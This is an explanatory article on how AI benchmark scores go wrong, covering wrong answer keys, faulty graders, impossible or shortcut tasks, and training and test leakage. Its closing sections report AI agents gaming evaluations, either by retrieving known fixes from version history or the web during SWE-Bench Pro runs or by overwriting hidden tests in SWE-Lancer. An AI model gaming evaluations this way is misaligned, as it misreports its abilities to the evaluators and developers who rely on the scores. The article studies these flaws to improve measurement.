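# Leakage, Grading Errors and Invalid Tasks in AI Benchmarks

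## How benchmarks produce a score and where the score can go wrong

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Researchers and companies run different AI systems on the same set and compare the scores. Faults in the benchmark can make these comparisons misleading. Some benchmarks have mistakes in their answer keys. Some have grading software that rejects correct solutions or accepts incorrect ones, or tasks that a system can complete without the skill being tested. Sometimes the questions were in the system's training data. A benchmark audit is a search for faults like these.

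### A multiple-choice question

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from virology to professional law. Each question, together with its four options, is an *item*. The *answer key* lists the letter of the option that counts as correct for each item. The *grader* determines whether a response passes, and here it can be a few lines of code that compare the model's letter with the letter in the key. The *score* is the share of items that the model passes, which would be about 25% with random guessing.

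An evaluation is "automated" if no one rereads the question during grading, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI evaluators. A mistake in the answer key therefore goes straight into the score. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) describes a formal logic item whose key counts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although the two formulas are equivalent. A model that understands the logic can still lose the point by picking the version without brackets.

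Longer answers can't be checked against a single correct letter, so a second language model often grades them. It uses a *rubric*, a written scale that states what a response must contain to earn each mark.

### A coding task

For code, the usual grader is a set of software tests. The best-known example is SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built from the public history of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. One task works like this:

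1. The raw material is an *issue*, a bug report or feature request that a user once posted, and the *pull request* with which a developer later resolved it. The pull request contains both the new code and new tests for it.
2. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It sees neither the developer's fix nor the tests.
3. The model writes a patch, a file that specifies which lines of the code to change.
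4. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The *pass-to-pass* tests already succeed on the old code and must go on succeeding, which shows that the patch has not broken something else.

A model resolves a task only if all of the task's tests pass, and its score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96%.

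The developer's fix is called the *reference solution*, or gold patch. The grader never compares the model's patch with it, so the model can fix the bug differently. Jimenez and colleagues used the reference solutions to select the benchmark's tasks. They started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each developer's fix, and dropped tasks where no test went from failing to passing or where the software would not install or run. This left 2,294 tasks.

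The whole procedure is attractive because it needs very little human labour. But the tests come from the same pull request as the fix, so a developer wrote them to check one particular solution, usually without intending to judge others. In about 60% of tasks, only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the model has fixed the issue, although a median of 51 tests per task check that the old behaviour still works.

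OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it. The obvious fix is to make the setting work, but the hidden test required the function to display a warning, in one exact wording, that the setting was obsolete. The developers had chosen that wording in a discussion that models could not see, so they would have to guess it.

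OpenAI suspected that tasks like this one made models look weaker than they were, and worked with the SWE-bench team on a cleaner subset. They recruited 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the benchmark. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe) on two questions: whether the issue left out so much that the task was unfair, and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either question, or if it had some other major fault.

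The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, 68.3% of the tasks were removed, which left roughly 540. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from these. It included as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour and picked the rest at random.

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the Verified subset. Some of that rise could reflect easier tasks, since the subset contains a larger share of quick fixes. But scores also rose when OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks.

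However, both of the review's main questions were meant to find tasks in which a good solution fails. A reviewer who noticed tests so weak that a bad patch would pass could only mention it in a free-text field. Reviewers also can't tell by reading a task whether it was in a model's training data. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that these public tasks were probably in the training data of models trained on internet text.

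### From ability to grade

Suppose a model passes a SWE-bench task, and someone concludes that it can fix software bugs. The conclusion rests on a chain:

ability ⇔ completed task ⇔ positive grade

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, define two kinds of validity. *Task validity* means that a system can complete the task if and only if it has the ability under test. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the system completed the task. They wrote these definitions for *agent benchmarks*, in which a model uses tools over many steps in a software environment, but they apply equally well to exam questions.

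Because each connection is an "if and only if", it can break in two ways. Task validity fails when a system can use a shortcut, as with the quarter of MMLU items that a random guesser gets right, or when a task is impossible even for a system that has the ability. Outcome validity fails when the grader accepts a wrong or incomplete response (a *false pass*) or rejects a correct one (a *false fail*). A typical false pass in coding is a patch that fixes the case in the bug report but fails in an unusual case that no test covers. Some failures fit more than one category. The scikit-learn task is a false fail if one blames the test for demanding too much, and an impossible task if one blames the issue for leaving out a requirement.

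False passes raise a score and false fails lower it, but the size of the effect depends on how good the model is. Let *p* be the share of tasks that a model really completes, *a* the share of its bad responses that the grader accepts, and *b* the share of its good responses that the grader rejects. Then

score = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

If a grader fails 10% of correct solutions and passes 10% of incorrect ones, a strong model that completes 90% of the tasks scores 82%, and a weak model that completes 20% scores 26%. The errors lower the strong model's score, raise the weak model's, and shrink the gap between them from 70 points to 56. Even a perfect model would score only 90%. So as models approach the top of a benchmark, the benchmark's own mistakes may account for a growing share of the points they miss.

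Real errors affect models less evenly than this. A test that requires a certain function name penalizes only the models that use another one. A wrong letter in an answer key marks every model that answers correctly as wrong and gives credit to any model that gives that wrong letter.

*Leakage* means that a model has been exposed to test items or their answers before or during the test. Researchers usually call exposure during training *contamination*. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. The students may not memorise every answer, but they will do better than those who never saw the material. For leakage during the test, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of models that search for benchmark answers online or find solution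 files left in the test environment.

Leakage can let a model complete a task without the ability the task is meant to measure, and the grading won't reveal it. If a model recalls the developer's fix from memory, it submits a correct patch, and a flawless grader will rightly pass it. In the formula above, leakage raises *p* itself. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, therefore treats prior exposure and test quality as separate questions that need separate checks. She adds that a careful review on the day of release can't settle the question of exposure, because a public benchmark continues to circulate afterwards.

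After a benchmark produces a score, people interpret it as a measure of some ability. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports that interpretation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, illustrates this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The task is to give a short answer, the grader checks for an exact match, and the score is supposed to represent "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Even if every item had a correct key, a fair grader and no history of leakage, success on these problems might not show reasoning of that general kind. Deciding whether it does requires an argument about what the items represent, which more careful checking of the items can't provide.

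### Who relies on the scores

Benchmark scores influence decisions well outside research. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson et al., 2025), a review of about 100 studies, notes that benchmarks steer AI development and are increasingly used in regulation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, lists procurement among the decisions that sound evaluation can inform. People who choose models professionally seem wary of the scores. In the 19 interviews behind *More than Marketing?* (2024), a low score could rule a model out, but a high score did not guarantee deployment. If so, a model that is wrongly failed can be rejected before anyone tries it on real work. AI laboratories also use benchmarks to judge whether models are dangerous. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* links benchmark results to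 the company's deployment and safety decisions, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified among its evaluations of autonomous AI research and development. For that purpose, a score that is too low is arguably worse than one that is too high, because it can hide an ability the laboratory was testing for.

### Audits before 2025

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for errors in the answer keys of ten of the most widely used test sets for images, text and audio. In these datasets the answer key is a label, such as "tiger" for a photograph. They flagged examples where a trained model gave the official label a low probability and another label a high one. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of them in two very large datasets.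 A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

On average, the workers confirmed errors in 51% of the examples the algorithm had flagged. The estimated error rate across the ten datasets averaged at least 3.3%, a minimum because nobody checked the unflagged examples. Rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, which contains sketches. "Error" is a broad term here. In the image dataset ImageNet, 2,916 labels failed the check, but the workers agreed on a single better label for only 1,428 of them. The remaining pictures fit two labels or neither, or the workers could not agree on them.

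Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset. But Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced the errors in the original labels more often than smaller ones, and these wrong answers were scored as correct.

Three years later, Gema and colleagues similarly checked MMLU by hand. Fourteen experts reviewed 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, for unclear wording or options, wrong answer keys, and questions with no correct answer or more than one. They estimate that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty. The faults are heavily concentrated in some subjects, such as virology, where 57 of the 100 sampled questions were faulty.

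Removing the faulty questions changed the models' rankings. In virology, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to joint first. But its original score was only three percentage points below the leader's, and with 43 sound questions left in the sample, a single question separated first place from fifth. Small leads on a subject like this probably meant little to begin with.

Another result pointed towards leakage. In law and formal logic, some models matched the official key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the key. This is plausible where the key is plainly wrong, but less so where the question is merely unclear, because a model may match the key by guessing what the examiner meant.

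From 2025 the audits came faster, and many of them dealt with agents and code:

- **July 2025:** Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten agent benchmarks.
- **November 2025:** Bean and colleagues published their review of construct validity.
- **February 2026:** OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.
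- **July 2026:** OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after an audit of SWE-Bench Pro.
- **December 2026:** Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder reported 63 wrong answer keys in MMLU, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026).

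## Checking answer keys and ambiguous questions

One of the 63 wrong keys that Yue and Vance found in MMLU belongs to an economics question. It asks what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. The definition of GDP is enough to check this:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + (exports − imports)

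Suppose a household pays $1,000 for the imported system. Consumption rises by $1,000 and net exports fall by $1,000, so GDP doesn't change. This is the right result because GDP measures domestic production, and nothing was produced in the US. EconoTimes reports that all 12 models in the study answered that GDP wouldn't change and were marked wrong. Whoever wrote the key may have considered only that imports are subtracted in the GDP formula.

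Most wrong keys take more work to establish than this one.

### How to re-check an item

A careful re-check of a question-and-answer benchmark goes roughly like this:

1. **Choose the items.** A random sample gives an error rate for the whole benchmark. A list of suspicious items yields more errors per hour of work, but no such rate.
2. **Hide the key.** A reviewer who has already seen the official answer can easily talk themselves into it.
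3. **Have experts solve the item.** At least two people who know the subject work separately and write down their reasoning.
4. **Compare their answers with the key.** This should be a comparison of content, not of option letters. The team behind *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) looked for repeated questions with conflicting keys in another dataset and at first counted 322. All but one disappeared when they compared the text of the answers, because the options came in a different order each time.
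5. **Settle disputes.** Another expert reads both sides' reasoning and decides, or records that the dispute is still open.
6. **Label the item** as correct, wrong, ambiguous, outdated or unanswerable.

The labels matter because items with different labels need different repairs. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a plainly wrong key from SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. Someone has 14 bags of cookies, 28 cookies and 86 candies, and the question is how many bags of cookies there are. The key is 2, and replacing it with 14 fixes the item. But changing the key can't fix a GSM8K problem that gives the number of cow stalls as ten at the start and twenty at the end, or an MMLU question about a curve whose equations are missing.

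"Outdated" applies mostly to fields that change, such as medicine. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models all missed the same 107 of 3,076 medical questions, and a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them. No doctor ruled on those 65, so they are best treated as candidates for step 3.

Published audits often skip a step, usually the second. In the largest re-check of Humanity's Last Exam, outside reviewers assessed each question together with its official answer and worked solution.

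### Error rates depend on which items people read

Vendrow and colleagues wanted to know whether the last few mistakes that models make on old, easy benchmarks come from the models or from errors in the benchmarks. They took samples from fifteen benchmarks, gave each question to several leading models, and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They deleted badly written questions and corrected wrong answer keys. A perfect score should be possible on the resulting "platinum" benchmarks.

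They deleted 26 of 300 GSM8K problems and corrected the answer key for one more. Together these make up 9% of the problems, although their introduction gives 5%, the figure that the Stanford AI Lab also cites. The rate varied widely between benchmarks. Only 2 of 270 high-school maths questions from MMLU were faulty, compared with 90 of 250 in HotpotQA, a reading test with open-ended questions whose acceptable answers are hard to list in full. In most of the fifteen benchmarks, label noise accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. The rest were real errors, and on most of the cleaned sets no model answered every question correctly.

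These rates are minimums, because nobody looks at an item if every model gives the same wrong answer as the key or reads an ambiguous question the way its author did.

Yue and Vance read far fewer items. They tested 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and examined only the 69 on which all 12 gave the same answer and that answer differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two items, one had no fully correct option, and experts picked a different option for the other.

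The result of 63 out of 69 shows that unanimous disagreement is a good warning sign, but we can infer very little from it about MMLU's error rate. Among the questions that both studies covered, the earlier expert review by Gema and colleagues had corrected 85 keys, and all 12 models disagreed with the original key in only 34 of these cases. If the models caught the same 40% of wrong keys elsewhere, the 5,406 questions would contain about 160 of them, or 3%. This estimate is rough because the wrong keys that a careful reader notices may also be the ones that models notice. It is compatible with the 6.49% from Gema and colleagues, who also counted unclear questions. In their virology sample, for instance, about a third of the questions had a wrong key and another seventh were unclear.

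MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, has had a much smaller check. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) covers 37 models and more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option against the key, and six of the seven turned out to have a wrong key or several correct options. There were also 160 questions that every model missed, but the key was fine for most of these. A question that every model misses may just be hard, so an error is more likely when the models also choose the same option.

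Even when models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be right, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), two models that were both wrong about an image question picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the pairing of items. The difficulty of the test also matters. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), when a panel of eight AI respondents agreed unanimously, its answer differed from the official key 13–22% of the time on three medical tests and 79% of the time on a much harder one. Some of those keys may be wrong, but surely not enough to explain the 79%. Replacing keys with the models' consensus would do little harm on MMLU, but on the harder test it would replace many correct keys with wrong ones.

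Tests written for people also have wrong answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave four statistics exams to AI models and reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right. It found wrong keys for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high-school exam, and none on an introductory college exam or a doctoral exam.

### Why the hardest exams collect wrong keys

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and questions the models could answer were rejected. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 questions that the models could not answer, and reviewers with graduate degrees then refined and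 selected from these. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, used its literature-search agent and independent experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

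One of the questions FutureHouse disputed is about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and its keyed answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second, and theory predicts that a larger amount would be a solid. Models would probably give a different answer, which would explain how the question passed a filter for questions that models get wrong.

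Scale AI responded by revising the exam's preprint and running its own check, which gave an error rate of 18%. That is well below FutureHouse's figure but still high for a test where a few points can separate leading models.

In February 2026, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a much bigger re-check, covering all 2,500 items. Outside experts judged each item's question, answer and worked solution, and several AI models made eight attempts at it. In-house experts then decided which items to accept unchanged, and accepted 668. For items that looked repairable, two expert teams separately proposed fixes, and a final reviewer chose between them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised items. The other 689 are still uncertain.

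The 1,143 answers were not necessarily all wrong, because ten of the audit's 19 defect categories concern the worked solution, which is not used in grading. Some of these defects are as mild as unnecessary steps. Zhai and colleagues also have a stake in the results, since they work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. After the revision, eight models scored 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or answer had been faulty. Better keys would be expected to raise scores, but the reviewers used model answers as part of their evidence, so some of the new agreement between models and keys resulted from the review method.

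The likeliest reason for all these errors is the filter itself. A model fails a question if the question is too hard for it, and it also fails if the key is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, whose 50,000 validation images people have relabelled twice. Under the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 tested classifiers got "wrong", the share is 61%. The relation is simple:

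share of wrong labels among survivors = π*c* / *f*

Here π is the share of wrong labels at the start, *c* is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive the filter, and *f* is the share of all images that survive it. With π = 11.1%, *f* = 3.8% and a result of 61%, *c* is about 21%. Fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images survive. The filter is meant to keep difficult images, but a wrongly labelled image is more than ten times as likely to survive it as a correctly labelled one.

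The same arithmetic applies to an exam. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts to write an HLE question had a wrong key, and that the models' answers never matched those keys. These 3,500 would make up 27% of the 13,000 that passed the difficulty check. This is only an illustration, since one contributor might try several versions of a question and later review must have caught some errors. Still, an ordinary rate of human error could lead to a result like FutureHouse's.

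An estimated 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a released benchmark, have wrong labels. The benchmark contains 10,980 images that the image model CLIP could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half come from ImageNet, so Guo could compare 5,464 of them with the human relabelling, and 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers. For the other half, which includes sketches and photographs of objects in odd positions, one person labelled 200 images without seeing any model's output. This annotator could decide 143 of them and found 41% of those labels wrong. The 36% estimate is a weighted average of these two rates.

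Guo also tried two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On a sample of the ImageNet half, this method flagged 17% of images, but 32% were actually mislabeled.

Choosing examples that models get wrong doesn't necessarily ruin a benchmark. ImageNet-A also kept images that a classifier got wrong, but people then picked out clear pictures of a single object. Guo found that about 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself, and the human selection probably helped keep that rate down.

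GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, selected for agreement among experts. Two expert validators answered each question, which stayed in the set if both gave the writer's answer, or if one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. GPQA's creators estimated on NYU's website that between 74% and 100% of questions have an objectively correct answer. The 74% figure comes from the unfiltered pool of questions, while 100% would require that no validator reached the writer's answer by luck or for a bad reason.

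No full re-check of GPQA Diamond has narrowed this range, although LabIndex, a catalogue of AI evaluations, attributes to the research group Epoch AI an estimate that 5–10% of the questions are invalid. The best score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* listing was 95.45% in September 2026. Unless the answers leaked, a model could hardly score that high if a quarter of the questions had no objective answer, so the share of sound questions is probably near the top of the range.

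### Keys that rules and programs produce

Many benchmarks use a rule or program to generate thousands of answer keys, and a mistake in that rule or program can recur in every item it affects.

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audits nine benchmarks that require a system to apply written rules to a case. In one of them, RuleArena Tax, a program computes the official answers for 300 tax returns. On one return, the taxpayer has to subtract line 21 from line 18 and enter zero if the result is zero or less. Line 18 is $7,102 and line 21 is $8,192, so the difference is −$1,090 and the correct entry is zero. The program omits this rule and carries −$1,090 forward. The remaining lines add $703, which makes the official answer a refund of $387. A model that follows the instructions calculates that the taxpayer owes $703 and is marked wrong.

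Restoring the missing rule changed 27 of the 300 answers. Rerunning the original program would not have exposed the error, because it would have produced the same wrong numbers, so the auditor has to work out the answers from the tax form.

A reference program can also be wrong and still give the right answer. In another tax case, from the DeonticBench benchmark, a taxpayer named Alice should get $2,000 for herself and $2,000 for her dependent father. The program counts the father twice and leaves Alice out, which gives the same total of $4,000. The answer key is still correct, but anyone who reuses the program for other returns or as training material also copies the bug. Xiao and Cai chose their benchmarks and many of their cases deliberately, so their findings don't provide an error rate for benchmarks of this kind.

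Labelling rules cause subtler errors in preference benchmarks, where each item contains two or more responses to a prompt and the key identifies the better one. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical method to flag suspect items in seven benchmarks and then inspected flagged items by hand. The most common fault was a mechanical labelling rule. For example, a builder may insert an error into one response and label it worse than a response without the error. But if the response without the error is also artificially short, the longer one can be more useful despite its error. Automatic judges also mislabel items. For a question about business etiquette in Japan, the preferred response wrongly states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, and Land and Bikel attribute the label to a judge that favoured long answers.

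Builders had copied some of the flagged errors from older datasets. Mistakes in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants of one question. It makes sense to trace where an item came from before paying an expert to solve it, since someone may already have corrected the original. Other flagged items had no single best answer because they had duplicate options, depended on a convention that the question didn't mention, or offered two responses of nearly equal quality.

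### When experts disagree

FutureHouse finds 29% of answers faulty and Scale AI finds 18%, so some of what the audits count as error may be disagreement among experts. Even for photographs, the two human relabellings of ImageNet agree on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images, and their estimates of the error rate are 11.1% and 15.7%.

The objection is weak for items like the imported entertainment system or the tax return, where anyone can follow the derivation and see which step failed. It is much stronger for questions that depend on conflicting literature. But whoever is right about those questions, accepting only one answer is still a problem, because if well-informed people disagree even after seeing each other's reasons, the grader will fail some models for a defensible answer.

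An auditor can't just delete every item on which experts disagree, though. Some experts will be wrong on a really hard question, and requiring unanimity would remove many of the questions that make a difficult exam worth having. GPQA's rule for validators seems better because it relies on argument rather than a vote. A question can stay despite one dissenting expert if somebody can identify that expert's mistake.

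Some disputes will remain after this, and the auditor should keep them separate from the confirmed errors. Zhai and colleagues record the source of the doubt for each of their 689 uncertain items, along with the kind of specialist who could resolve it. Xiao and Cai are also reluctant to replace a key unless the visible rules and facts require a different one. In PolicyGuardBench, where a model judges whether a series of actions broke a policy, they found identical inputs with opposite labels. A system that always gives the same answer to the same input must fail on at least 61 of the 11,545 records in the stricter test set. The records don't show which label is right, so Xiao and Cai left them unresolved. They also rejected one proposed correction to another benchmark as a false alarm.

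When items are disputed, the error rate should be a range, with the low end counting all of them as sound and the high end counting all of them as faulty. Guo did this for ImageNet-A, where the annotator had marked 60 of 200 images as unclear, and the estimate of 10% became a range of 7% to 37%. On FutureHouse's figures, the share of faulty chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam would be about 30% to 50%, depending on whether the fifth classed as "nuanced" are counted as faulty.

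## Checking that a task requires the ability it is meant to test

An item with an undisputed answer key can still be a poor test, because the task may be impossible or have a shortcut.

BrowseComp is meant to test whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. But according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, models without any search tools answered between 11% and 44.5% of its questions from memory. On LiveBrowseComp, a newer version that prevents this, none of them reached 2% without tools. With tools, they scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Other tasks are impossible, usually for a simple reason, such as a website that has changed since the benchmark came out.

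### An agent that does nothing

τ-bench simulates customer service. An agent receives the rules of an airline or a shop, talks to a simulated customer, and can change records in a database. Afterwards the grader compares the database with the state it should be in. On some tasks it also looks for certain text in the agent's replies.

In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, find that it is non-refundable, and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and the grader requires no particular text for this task, so an agent that returns an empty response also passes.

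Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks have this flaw. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. Repeating the test doesn't lower the idle agent's score, because it passes the same tasks every time. An agent that replies with the entire database scores slightly higher, with 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, because a few other tasks accept any reply that contains the right text.

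A real agent can fail a refusal task by giving in and cancelling the ticket, so these tasks do test something, and it would be a mistake to subtract 38 points from every agent's score. But the grader gives the same score to an agent that applied the rule and one that crashed before reading the request. A stricter grader could also require that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why it was refusing.

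Developers can find flaws like this before release, and they don't need a language model to do it:

1. Run an agent that ends every task immediately. It should score zero.
2. Run an agent that acts or answers at random, several times, since its luck will vary. It should do no better than the format of the tasks makes unavoidable, such as 25% on four-option questions.
3. Read every task that either agent passes, and repair the task or its grader.

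On τ-bench, the idle agent would have exposed the refusal tasks. A random agent might have exposed some of the tasks in which the only required text is as short as "4". Yet Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and credited only GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, with reporting a trivial baseline, which was a search engine.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The check for trivial agents is part of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. To build the checklist, Zhu and colleagues collected 78 benchmarks from the model announcements and technical reports that eight AI developers published between January 2024 and March 2025, and from award winners at academic conferences. They excluded those without multi-step tasks, such as plain question-and-answer sets, and studied 17 agent benchmarks. They based the checks on good practice and known faults in these benchmarks, research on software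 testing, and their own experience building benchmarks.

The checklist covers tasks, graders and reporting. Its ten task checks are below, each with a fault or gap that the team recorded.

| Check | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| The instructions specify tool versions | KernelBench, a test of writing fast programs for graphics chips, doesn't specify the version of the programming platform |
| Outside services are available, with adequate limits | A site in WebArena, a set of web tasks, limits how many requests an agent can make |
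| The evaluation detects a service failure and stops | WebArena has no proper handling for this, so an outage can look like the agent's failure |
| Nothing remains from earlier tasks | BIRD, a database benchmark, doesn't reset its database between runs |
| The agent can't reach the answers | KernelBench runs the reference program first, and its results can stay in memory that the agent's program can read |
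| The environment stays the same after release | OSWorld, a set of computer-use tasks, depends on live websites |
| Someone has verified the answers | WebArena has no procedure for confirming what its two annotators wrote |
| Someone has verified that each task is clear and possible | A BIRD question about the country with the smallest population doesn't specify what to do about ties |
| An automatic solver completes every task | BIRD, GAIA, OSWorld and WebArena have no such solver |
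| Developers have investigated odd results in trial runs | An agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of WebArena tasks |

The automatic solver is the counterpart of the idle agent. If it completes every task, they are all possible, but it can't reveal whether any has a shortcut. An easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on difficult tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

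Zhu and colleagues then applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks, giving one point for each check passed, and ran experiments to measure the faults they found. Seven benchmarks had flaws in their tasks, seven in their graders, and all ten in their reporting. Eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design.

These counts give minor and serious faults equal weight. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, is among the seven with flawed tasks only because its instructions omit the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs, is also among them because agents could overwrite the hidden tests that graded them and score 100% without completing any job. That score would take a deliberate attack, and no ordinary model had come close to it.

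τ-bench is not among the seven at all. Zhu and colleagues introduce it as an example of poor task validity, but their detailed assessment treats the flaw as a grading problem and passes τ-bench on all ten task checks. Either description is defensible, since a stricter grader would remove the shortcut. But a reader who looked only at the task ratings would miss one of the worst shortcuts in the study.

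### Tasks that the environment makes impossible

A task can become impossible after a benchmark is released. Some of OSWorld's graders check for particular elements of a live web page, so they can stop working when the page changes. When Zhu and colleagues tested the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome browser section, 13 no longer worked. They estimate that this lowered the score of the best open-source agent by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, this is the largest possible reduction, and the estimate is correct only if the agent would pass all 13 tasks once they were repaired.

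Sometimes the fault is in the software around the task. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), two tasks in SWE-bench Verified fail even when the agent's patch is correct, because the test environment is set up inconsistently. Others fail occasionally because they rely on outside web addresses that don't always respond. On SWE-Bench Pro, three of the 731 public tasks always failed when the evaluators ran them on one of Amazon's cloud services. This lowers the highest possible score by 0.41 points, and an evaluator using other machines might never notice the failures. Rerunning the reference solutions on one's own machines is therefore worthwhile, even if the benchmark's developers have already run them.

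### Answers found during the test

An idle agent and a random agent can expose only shortcuts that take no skill. A capable agent may also come across the answer while it works, whether in a file or memory that the developers failed to clear, in the later history of a software project, or on the web. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a blog post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman call this "solution contamination" and distinguish it from "grader gaming", in which a model exploits a gap in the scoring.

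Coding benchmarks made from past bugs are especially likely to leak their answers, because somebody has already fixed each bug. A copy of a software project normally includes its version history, which contains the fix unless the benchmark's developers remove everything after the task's starting point. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* compares the public SWE-Bench Pro environments with copies that had the later history removed. When two Qwen models were told to inspect the history, they scored 17% and 21% higher in the public environments than in the cleaned copies. Most evaluators give no such hint, so this is closer to a worst case than to a normal run.

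But recent models often look for the fix without a hint. Jain reran SWE-Bench Pro after removing the history and most internet access, and reported the results in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post from the coding-tool company Cursor. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor has an interest in this result because it promotes its own private benchmark, but its model also had the largest drop.

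An AI auditor read the 731 runs by Opus 4.8 and judged that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, more often from the web than from the history. Those runs would account for about 55 of the model's 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 points when Jain blocked access to both sources. The model could apparently have solved most of these tasks without retrieving the fix.

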